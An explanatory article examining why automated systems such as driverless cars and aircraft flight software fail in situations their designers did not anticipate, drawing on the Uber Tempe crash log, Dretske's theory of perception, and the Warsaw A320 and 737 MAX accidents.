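# Why automated systems fail in unanticipated situations, and the gap between sensing and understanding

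## What counts as a situation a system was not designed for?

An automated system is a machine or program, such as an autopilot, a lift or a driverless taxi, that does a job without a person controlling it moment by moment. Makers design these systems for conditions they can foresee, but the systems regularly meet others. For example, a police officer may stand in a junction and wave cars through a red light. Human drivers follow the officer and ignore the light. A driverless car in full working order may detect the officer and measure their distance and speed accurately, yet still wait, because nothing in its rules or training connects a waving arm with permission to pass a red light.

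### From sensor to action

Most automated systems work in five steps: they sense, recognise, predict, decide and act. At the junction, cameras and laser rangefinders sense an upright object some metres ahead. Software recognises the object as a "pedestrian", predicts that the pedestrian will stay in the road, decides to wait, and keeps the brakes on. The sensing was correct, but the recognition was only partly correct. A person is there, but the system has no category for a person with authority over the traffic, so none of the later steps take that authority into account. "Understanding", applied to a machine, means here only that the system uses what a thing is to predict what will happen and choose a fitting action, and doesn't imply consciousness.

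Programmers can implement these steps with written rules, stating each triggering condition and its response beforehand. They can also use a trained model, supplying a large set of examples and running an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. Many systems mix the two. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a car whose trained model labels an animal in the road, after which a rule makes the car stop. If the model mislabels the animal, the car applies the wrong rule, and if the model gives no label, the car may not apply any rule.

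How often a system encounters something its designers did not account for depends heavily on where it operates. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction between closed and open systems. A lift is fairly closed because its shaft stays free of other objects, its doors open at a fixed number of floors, and engineers can define and measure nearly everything that affects it. In an open setting such as street traffic, designers have to imagine the scenarios their automation will face, and nobody can check that the set is complete.

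Engineers call a system brittle when it performs well within a set of assumptions but fails sharply just outside them. In Cummings's example, a vision system that finds lane markings by their edges can lose them when snow hides part of the line, whereas a driver easily fills in the rest. Cummings was writing about the vision systems of 2021, and some of their weaknesses may have shrunk since, but the definition of brittleness doesn't depend on them.

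### The stated domain, and what happens at its edge

Makers of automated vehicles state some of their assumptions in the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the driving system is meant to work, including roads, speeds, weather and places. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, follow the European Union's definition, which also covers time of day and the presence of certain traffic or road features.

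A domain of this sort describes conditions rather than listing events. A dry afternoon on a mapped city street is well inside the domain of a driverless taxi, but the officer can still step into the junction that afternoon. Kröger and Brettin, drawing together several countries' regulations, write that a driving system must handle all nominal and "reasonably foreseeable" traffic scenarios within its domain. A situation that is not reasonably foreseeable can therefore fall inside the domain even though the rules don't require the maker to have prepared for it.

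When a system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, such as alerting a person or stopping. For a vehicle, the fallback ends in the minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. The driving that gets the vehicle there, such as pulling onto the shoulder, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin caution that the minimal risk condition is the least risky state available in the circumstances and is not necessarily safe. Under the EU regulation they cite, a fully automated vehicle may leave that state only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

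A fallback also needs a trigger. The car facing the police officer has none, because its software treats waiting at a red light as normal driving.

Whether a human is expected to catch such a case depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. Up to level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the system drives and the person may look away, but must take control when the system requests it. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody in the vehicle needs to stand ready as long as it stays within its domain, and the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Level 5 removes the limits of the domain. Level 3 depends most on the request to take control, because if the system does not detect a problem, it issues no request and the person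 continues to look away.

### Four explanations for one stopped car

A car stopped in a live lane looks much the same to a bystander whatever the cause. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a vehicle to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and sorted them into three groups: driving failures inside the domain the vehicle was designed for, the limits of that domain, and events "unexpected, unconsidered by design". Working out what went wrong requires separating four explanations.

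A component may have broken, which Van Paassen and colleagues call basic failure. They trace most of these failures to sensors and to actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands. Errors in the calculation itself are rare but do happen. On Qantas flight 72, the aircraft's electronics sent some data under the wrong label, which corrupted the readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The errors were brief and intermittent, so they got past the software check for bad data. Van Paassen and colleagues treat the case as a basic error combined with a flaw in the design of the algorithm, so a broken component does not always fully explain a failure.

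In other cases, every part works, but the vehicle has met a condition that its makers knew about and excluded, such as snow for a taxi restricted to dry streets. Kröger and Brettin cite proposals to make this limit less abrupt by adding small supplementary domains in which a vehicle carries on with reduced abilities, for example by driving more slowly in freezing weather. The boundary is already unclear. Their list puts local heavy rain under failures inside the domain and "no reliable information" from the sensors under domain limits, but a single cloudburst could produce both.

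A third possibility is that the designers foresaw the condition and handled it badly. When a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the cabin lost pressure. Boeing's designers had planned for a loss of pressure and had apparently fitted a device that automatically opens the flight-deck door in response. The device worked, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Van Paassen and colleagues class this as design-induced failure, in which the hardware functions as wired and programmed but the result still works against the people on board.

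The remaining explanation is that nobody on the design team thought of the situation. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up slowly to get more room and expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, so the two collided.

Trucks back up every day, of course. "Nobody foresaw it" is a statement about the design team and what it prepared for. It says little about how rare the event is. An unanticipated situation, in the sense that matters for the rest of the subject, is one for which the designers gave the system no rule, no category and no adequate training examples. (With trained models the wider problem goes by the name of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use.)

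Situations can also be unanticipated to different degrees. Under the heading "unexpected, unconsidered by design", Kröger and Brettin include hazards that people could have foreseen but didn't consider, hazards that designers considered but that exceeded the values they had assumed, and combinations of events beyond anyone's imagination. They also include situations that designers anticipated but excluded as extremely improbable.

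### The known and the unknown, the safe and the unsafe

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, is a car industry standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. BSI, the British standards body, contrasts it with the older ISO 26262 series, which deals with system failures. ISO 21448 covers gaps in the specification, such as a missing requirement that the car obey police officers. It also covers performance that falls short of the specification, such as when the car is required to obey police officers but cannot recognize one in the rain.

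ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The examples below are illustrative.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A working traffic light turns red on a dry day, and the car stops. | Somebody in a carnival costume crosses the road. Nobody planned for costumes, but the software labels the figure a pedestrian and the car stops. |
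| **Hazardous** | Snow hides the lane lines. The engineers have recorded that their camera loses them. | A truck backs towards a shuttle whose designers wrote no rule for it. |

Makers use the grid to move scenarios from one category to another. Testing or an accident turns an unknown hazard into a known one. A redesign, or a restriction on where the vehicle may go, then makes the known hazard acceptable. The engineering firm Validas concludes in *What Is ISO 21448?* that once an unknown scenario becomes known, the makers have to update the cars already on the road.

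The costume is less reassuring than it looks. The car behaved correctly and nobody learned why, so the next costume may turn out differently.

Unknown hazards, which ISO calls Area 3, are harder to evaluate than known ones. ISO's draft of the standard covers their evaluation in its own chapter, separate from the acceptance of remaining risk from known hazards. Developers can't list hazards they haven't thought of, but they can drive or simulate many miles and estimate how often surprises still occur. That rate is useful, but it doesn't tell developers what the next surprise will be. ISO therefore sets the goal as the absence of *unreasonable* risk.

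The police officer scenario can fall in different parts of the grid. A company that has trained its cars on hand signals knows the scenario, but a competitor may not. The hazard also depends on the circumstances, since a car waiting at a red light is harmless unless it is holding up an ambulance.

### The quarrel over "automation failure"

Whether that waiting car has *failed* is a separate question, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, disagree on it. The answer affects what goes into accident statistics and what researchers test in simulators.

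Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, complained that their field had hardly defined its key term, "automation failure", so researchers were unsure which failures made a fair test of their theories about human performance. They rejected both the narrowest and the broadest definitions. The narrow definition, as Cooke summarises it in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, covers only failures of the automated system itself. The broad one also covers any misconception a person has about the automation. A speaker at a National Academies event took something close to the broad view, listing hardware failure, software failure, and automation that "fails to perform as the human expects".

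Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation events to argue against the narrow definition. Cooke describes the pattern as automation working as designed on false data from another part that had failed. In the best-known example, the Boeing 737 MAX, a sensor gave a bad reading and the flight-control software responded as programmed. Skraaning and Jamieson call such cases systemic automation failures. They place them between elementary failures, in which one piece of automation malfunctions, and breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation. They exclude slips by people and organisations from the automation-induced categories.

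The journal printed fifteen commentaries, and many of them drew the boundary differently. Van Paassen and colleagues concede that an engineer may not consider a sensor part of "the automation proper", but argue that pilots care about function and see the loss of a function as a failure, regardless of which component caused it. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, prefers to study what the crew can see of the automation's state, because a safety event can still occur when automation "performs as designed". Cooke wants to analyse the whole system of people, machines and organisations. In the 737 MAX case, that includes both the sensor and Boeing's failure to draw pilots' attention to the new software.

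Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, defines automation failure broadly as performance that does not meet a widely accepted standard or expectation, but points out that this leaves much open. Someone still has to set the standard and decide where the system ends. The label also affects who gets blamed. Chiou argues that when an accident is called an automation failure, investigators look at how engineers developed and tested the technology, whereas calling it a human performance problem turns their attention to the operator's training. Neither label leads them to examine a company or regulator that knew of the weakness and did nothing about it.

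If the term is widened to cover every bad outcome, it no longer separates one kind from another. It also becomes harder to study, because an experimenter can stage a faulty sensor in a simulator much more easily than a faulty safety culture. Expectations are also an unreliable measure. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams photographed targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some trials a display failed. In others the failure came from a teammate whom the researchers presented as an autonomous system but who was a person following a script. Teams worked around the broken display by passing each other the missing information. With the supposed AI they could only repeat the request, and many gave up and moved on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants concluded that the mistake must be their own, since the AI ought to know the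 task better than they did. Counting failures by those participants' expectations would have missed some that the researchers had planted.

Even so, the narrow definition is the wrong one for unanticipated situations. A system that meets something its designers overlooked has usually worked exactly as designed, so a count that uses the narrow definition stays near zero however often this happens. A count of unmet expectations does include the car at the red light, but whoever keeps it has to state whose expectations they were.

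## What is the difference between detecting something and recognising it?

Detection means registering and measuring a thing, and recognition means putting it in a category. On most drives, the two happen so close together that there is no reason to separate them. But on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car hit and killed a woman it had detected more than five seconds earlier but had not correctly recognised. Investigators published an almost moment-by-moment log of what the car measured and, separately, how it classified her.

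### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. The main record is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Shortly before ten in the evening, the car was driving itself north along Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The road was dry and had working streetlights. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

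The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where the object would go. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
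| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
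| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her either as a stationary object in another lane or as traffic moving along that lane, so it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. When she came partly into the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her on the right. That plan made sense only if she stayed still, but she was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later it no longer worked.

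### Why the label decided the prediction

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the typical goal attached to its label and from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. Three design choices made the label decisive.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. At 5.6 seconds, the radar had estimated the woman's speed. When the lidar picked up an unknown object at 5.2 seconds, the software treated it as new and had no speed for it. The same thing happened at each later change of label. The software could only tell that she was moving across the road by comparing her current position with her earlier ones, which it kept discarding.

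The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". Their direction of travel was unknown, so it assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This is an odd default, because not knowing where an object is going is a reason to allow for several paths rather than one.

The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, so the correct label would not have produced a correct prediction at once, but it probably would have soon afterwards. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual account of the software from the same investigation, the system could predict such a pedestrian's path from her observed velocity as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Keeping that label would have preserved the evidence that she was crossing. When a wrong label held long enough for a short history to build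 up, at 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted that she would continue along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles in that lane normally do.

It is less clear why the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and NTSB gives two explanations. In its account of the log, NTSB says this happened because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. In its later analysis, NTSB says the software could identify pedestrians but never assigned them the goal of jaywalking, and that it separately failed to identify this pedestrian, which is a hard task for any such system. The later analysis fits the rest of the record better, because the software had a procedure for predicting the paths of pedestrians outside crosswalks, which it would not have needed if it never classified anyone there as a pedestrian.

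Uber expected its cars to encounter jaywalkers. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The crossing was unanticipated only in that nobody had given the software an adequate way to handle it. NTSB called the risk anticipated and faulted Uber for failing to manage it.

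### One second without braking

The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a rate of change in deceleration, called jerk, above 5 m/s² per second. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take over.

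Uber told investigators that it had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, hard braking within the software's limits could no longer do that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

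The operator was the main safeguard, but she was looking down for most of those seconds. A camera in the car recorded her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had put her phone there, streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, slightly before the radar detected the woman, and lasted about 5 seconds. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after.

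NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see the woman and respond. The labels therefore explain why the automation was no help, which is a narrower matter than why the woman died. (Why people stop watching a machine that usually works is a subject in itself.)

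### What earlier recognition would have been worth

A short calculation puts a price on each lost second. A car moving at speed *v*, with time *t* left before impact, is a distance of *v* × *t* from the point of collision. A car that brakes evenly at a deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*² / 2*a* to stop. Setting the two distances equal gives the braking it needs:

*a* = *v* / 2*t*

Halving the time left doubles the braking required, because the time left is in the denominator. The formula gives these values for the speeds in the log.

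| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Deceleration needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 45 |

When the radar first detected something, the car could have stopped as gently as a driver does at a traffic light. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it needed to brake firmly, but still well within Uber's limit of 7 m/s². By the time the software predicted a collision, the car needed to brake harder than the limit allowed.

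The road allowed harder braking than the software did. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that stretch, so by this idealised calculation it could still just have stopped in time if it had braked 1.2 seconds before impact. After the one-second delay, stopping in time would have required about five times the deceleration the tyres could deliver.

The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, that the road is level, and that the car would otherwise have held its speed. The car was in fact already slowing a little for a planned right turn, so the true distances are shorter and the true requirements about 5 per cent higher. Uber's limit on jerk matters more. At 5 m/s² per second, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Including this delay moves the last moment at which the car could have begun a full stop within its own limits from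 about 1.4 to about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system first labelled her a "bicycle" half a second before that deadline, and it predicted that she was standing still.

In another respect the formula sets too strict a requirement, because the car did not have to stop, only to arrive after the woman had walked clear. Volvo simulated what the car's original emergency braking system would have done, using 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. Uber had that system switched off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulation the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which makes its result optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed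 course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

A sensor can work perfectly and still provide too little information for software to recognise an object. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, so the software may have had little useful imagery for most of the approach. The best evidence that the sensors did provide enough information is a test Uber ran afterwards. According to the NTSB, Uber fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. This version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross. It began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, when a little over 2 m/s² would have stopped the car. The result indicates that the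 data contained the information needed to recognise her. It is weak evidence of how the newer software would handle other unanticipated situations, because Uber ran the test itself and had finished that version six months after the crash, with full knowledge of it.

### What a category adds to a measurement

Sensors measure where an object is and how it is moving now. To plan a drive, the software must also predict where the object will be in a few seconds, which no sensor can measure. Over half a second, it can extend the current motion in a straight line, because few things on a road change course that quickly. Over five seconds, the prediction depends heavily on what the object is. A parked van will probably still be there, a cyclist will probably follow the lane, and a pedestrian may stop, turn back or keep walking. The software can't make this kind of prediction without a category, and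 if the category is wrong, it makes a different prediction with no particular sign of the error. In Tempe, the software alternated between these two failures, and the car kept its speed both times.

Philosophers drew a similar distinction long before anyone built such a car. In ordinary English, a person can see a daffodil without seeing that it is a daffodil. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of perception on this difference. In a passage from his 1969 book *Seeing and Knowing*, quoted in the forum post *Dretske on seeing*, a person sees a thing in the basic sense when they visually differentiate it from its immediate surroundings. They need not have any belief about what it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* calls this "simple seeing" and contrasts it with "seeing that", which involves a concept. Dretske called the two non-epistemic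 and epistemic seeing.

In his later *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) explains the step from detecting to recognising in terms of information. He imagines a speedometer that can register any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, connected to a device that plays one of four tones to tell a novice driver which gear to use. At 43 mph, the pointer shows 43 and the device plays its third tone, which covers every speed from 25 to 49 mph. If all speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries about 6.65 bits of information and the third tone carries 2. Dretske argues that this loss is necessary, because a system has not classified anything until it treats different speeds, such as 32 and 43 mph, as the same for some purpose.

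A learner may therefore not need better eyesight to recognise something. Dretske describes a child who has not yet learned what daffodils are, and a nearsighted teacher who has. The child may see the flower in more detail than the teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child lacks a way to extract that fact from what she already sees, and a magnifying glass would not provide one. Uber's re-run of the crash data is close to an experiment on this point. When the company ran the same sensor data through changed software, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian.

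The comparison also shows a fault in the original design. Classifying means discarding detail, and the designers have to choose which detail the later steps can do without. Once the software had a correct label, it could safely have dropped the pedestrian's height, her clothing and the exact outline of the bicycle. It still needed her earlier positions, because they were the best evidence of where she was going. It could have kept a list of them alongside whatever label it was using, and Uber made that change after the crash.

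The article *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing* argues that Dretske's thesis is in one clear sense trivial, because his opponents need not deny that people can be visually confronted with things they fail to notice. That may be a fair complaint about a theory of human vision, where the dispute is over what counts as seeing. It has less force for a machine, because engineers can build detection and classification as separate steps and log the output of each. However, only the part of Dretske's account that deals with information carries over to machines. His 1969 definition requires the thing to look some way to the person who sees it, and we need not suppose that anything looks any way to a lidar.

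### Filling gaps from expectation

Dretske's child can learn to identify daffodils, but Cummings claims that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning, which is half of the reasoning people use in perception. She takes from cognitive science the distinction between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a model of the world from what the senses take in, and top-down reasoning, in which a person's expectations shape what they perceive. The driver who fills in a lane line under snow uses both, seeing the visible pieces and inferring the rest from experience.

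Cummings's other illustration is the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three V shapes and three discs, each disc with a wedge missing. Most people see two large triangles, one over the other, although the upper one has no outline of its own. She says a vision algorithm would learn only that the image contains Vs and incomplete discs. Programmers could label thousands of such pictures "triangle", but she reports that at the time of writing such efforts had failed to make algorithms recognise visual illusions.

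Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping between clear lane lines is a skill, and machines do it well. Stopping at a stop sign means choosing and applying a rule. Recognising a stop sign half covered by leaves takes knowledge of what the hidden part probably looks like, and sorting out contradictory signs takes expert judgement. The higher the uncertainty, the more the driver relies on top-down reasoning. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong, but she doubts that this can keep up, since every new sensor or condition requires more data.

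Cummings counts the Tempe crash among the cases that support her. She argues that the car's bottom-up automation failed and that the person in the driver's seat did not realise the car still needed her judgement. The log supports the second claim better than the first, because Uber's software did contain expectations. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes and used this to predict movements that the sensors could not show, much as a driver infers where a lane line runs under snow. The assumption was wrong for a woman on foot. One passage in the accident report says that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. If so, the software did reason from the top down, but its expectation about where pedestrians belong would have interfered with recognising one.

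The software did lack a way for evidence to correct an expectation. A driver who sees a shape in the dark may wonder whether it is a cyclist or somebody pushing a bicycle, but they still see one object moving closer to their lane. That sideways movement is evidence against its being a vehicle following the road. When Uber's software changed an object's label, it deleted the record of the object's movement. Cummings's argument therefore holds in a narrower form, that people keep track of an object while they change their minds about what it is. How far this applies to the much larger models that companies have trained since 2021 is a separate question.

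Expectation can mislead people too. Because the mind readily fills gaps, people sometimes see things that do not exist, such as the upper triangle in Kanizsa's drawing. A car that filled gaps in the same way would sometimes brake for objects that are not there.

### Could the car have braked without a label?

A designer might try to do without the label that caused so much trouble. Suppose a car slowed for any solid object whose measured motion would bring it into the car's path. If the woman was walking steadily in a straight line, as Volvo's simulation assumed, she was on a converging path from the first detection, and a car with this rule would have started to slow seconds earlier. So recognising her as a pedestrian was not strictly necessary to save her life, and the Tempe crash does not show that a car must identify an object to avoid it.

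Such a rule still needs a small part of what recognition provides. To measure motion, the software has to judge that an object in the latest scan is the same one it detected in the previous scan. This is easier than identifying the object, but Uber's software discarded that match whenever the object's label changed.

The larger problem is false braking. At 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, a car making a gentle stop at 2 m/s² has to start braking 5 seconds before it would otherwise reach a person. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow for people walking towards its path from up to 7 metres away. On a city street, most of them will stop at the kerb. If the car instead waited and braked at 7 m/s², it would need only about 1.4 seconds, in which a walker covers 2 metres. Far fewer people would trigger the brakes, but each mistake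 would be a violent stop in moving traffic. Correct categories make this trade-off easier because they let a car slow early for a child running after a ball and carry on past an adult waiting to cross.

A needless hard stop is dangerous mainly to people in and behind the car. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures don't show how many followed an unnecessary stop, but they make Uber's worry about false alarms easier to understand. Real emergencies are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber them. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber gave a similar but broader reason early in the investigation, saying that it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce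 the potential for erratic behaviour.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking may be reasonable on technical grounds in a system that its makers expect to make mistakes. It objected to combining that delay with a rule against hard braking once a crash had become unavoidable, in a car whose original emergency braking system Uber had switched off. Braking late still reduces the force of an impact, and by that stage there was little doubt that something was in the way.

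After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision as well as to prevent one, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² can stop in time if it starts 0.8 seconds before it would hit someone. A walker covers little more than a metre in that time, so the car can wait much longer than at higher speeds before judging whether somebody is really going to step out. The result therefore doesn't show whether the same changes would cause more false alarms at 45 mph, the speed at which Uber had been testing in Tempe.

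Braking for anything on a converging path also helps only when stopping is the right response. It would not help the car that waits at a red light while a police officer waves it through, because that car has already stopped and needs to recognise that the person waving is a police officer before it can move off.

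## Why do systems built from written rules fail when events depart from the plan?

A programmer could try to help the car at the red light with a rule to drive on if a person in police uniform stands in the junction and beckons. The car can't measure authority over traffic, so the rule uses a uniform, a position and an arm movement instead. These usually go with authority, but a road worker in an orange jacket may have the authority without the uniform, and an officer may be beckoning to a colleague across the street.

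Rules that act on the physical world nearly always depend on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a state of the world. They fail when the proxy no longer matches that state, even though the code runs exactly as specified. Adaptive cruise control, for example, slows a car to keep its distance from the one in front, and treats an empty lane ahead as a sign that the car can speed up. In *Making Automation Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, the design researcher Donald Norman describes cars that accelerate as their drivers leave a highway, because there is suddenly no car in front. The sensor correctly detects an empty lane, but the car is now on an exit ramp.

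### Warsaw, 1993: is the aircraft on the ground?

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (about 83 mph) and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

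An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Using the spoilers or reversers in the air could be disastrous, so the designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. The software could not measure this directly. It unlocked the spoilers if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots. It unlocked the reversers only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

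The crew had heard reports of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and flew faster than normal as a precaution. The control tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but by then the wind was behind them. The crew tilted the aircraft to the right to counter the crosswind and touched down on the right wheels, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, after the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work, and asked the other pilot for help. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

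Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated how much weight the aircraft's wheels were carrying. At 149 knots, about when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still holding up 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes the two shock absorbers needed between them. Even a level landing would therefore have meant a delay of about 4 seconds. Spoilers normally remove this lift and press the wheels onto the runway, but the rule prevented them from deploying until the wheels were already carrying enough weight.

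The wheel-speed test failed for a related reason. Worn tyres with little weight on them slid over the water and did not spin up. The excess speed had undermined both tests, so the wheel-speed test was not an independent backup.

Leyman estimated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of 3 knots. Airbus's manual allowed only 15. The Warsaw crew were flying 29 knots above the normal approach speed as they neared the runway.

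The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the braking logic as one factor in their actions. It noted that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. In Leyman's model, removing only the braking delay would have stopped the aircraft after 2,745 metres, and limiting only the extra speed to 20 knots would have stopped it after 2,700. Both distances fit on the runway, but the first leaves just 55 metres to spare, and Leyman had to estimate some of the model's inputs. He saw little point in trying to isolate a single cause. Either way, the rule had a gap, because the designers had not provided for an aircraft running along the runway while its wings still carried most of its weight.

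### The 737 MAX: is the nose too high?

In Warsaw, the sensors measured load and wheel speed correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the rule relied on a reading that was false.

The MAX has larger engines than the model before it, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, when the wing meets the air at such a steep angle that it begins to lose lift, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS to give the column the required feel, though people often call it an anti-stall system.

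MCAS was meant to respond to a steep angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As a proxy, it used the reading from one small vane on the side of the fuselage. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the rule as Boeing delivered it. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and the vane's reading exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, the software pushed the nose down.

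On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left vane reading about 21 degrees higher than its right. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left vane, and an engineer had fitted it the day before the flight. The cockpit instruments showed a fairly level aircraft at a fairly high speed, which contradicted the stall warning. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. After a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, regulators grounded the model.

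MCAS acted repeatedly because it relied on another proxy, treating a pilot's release of a switch as the end of the episode. The switch, on the control column, stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would return the aircraft completely to balance before letting go. If the vane still read high five seconds after the release, MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to the FAA, each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its position, so any movement the pilot had not corrected added up.

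On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work against a pilot's pull, so the engineers disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back was the strongest available evidence that the pilot wanted the nose up, but it no longer had any effect on the stabiliser. The crew didn't know any of this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

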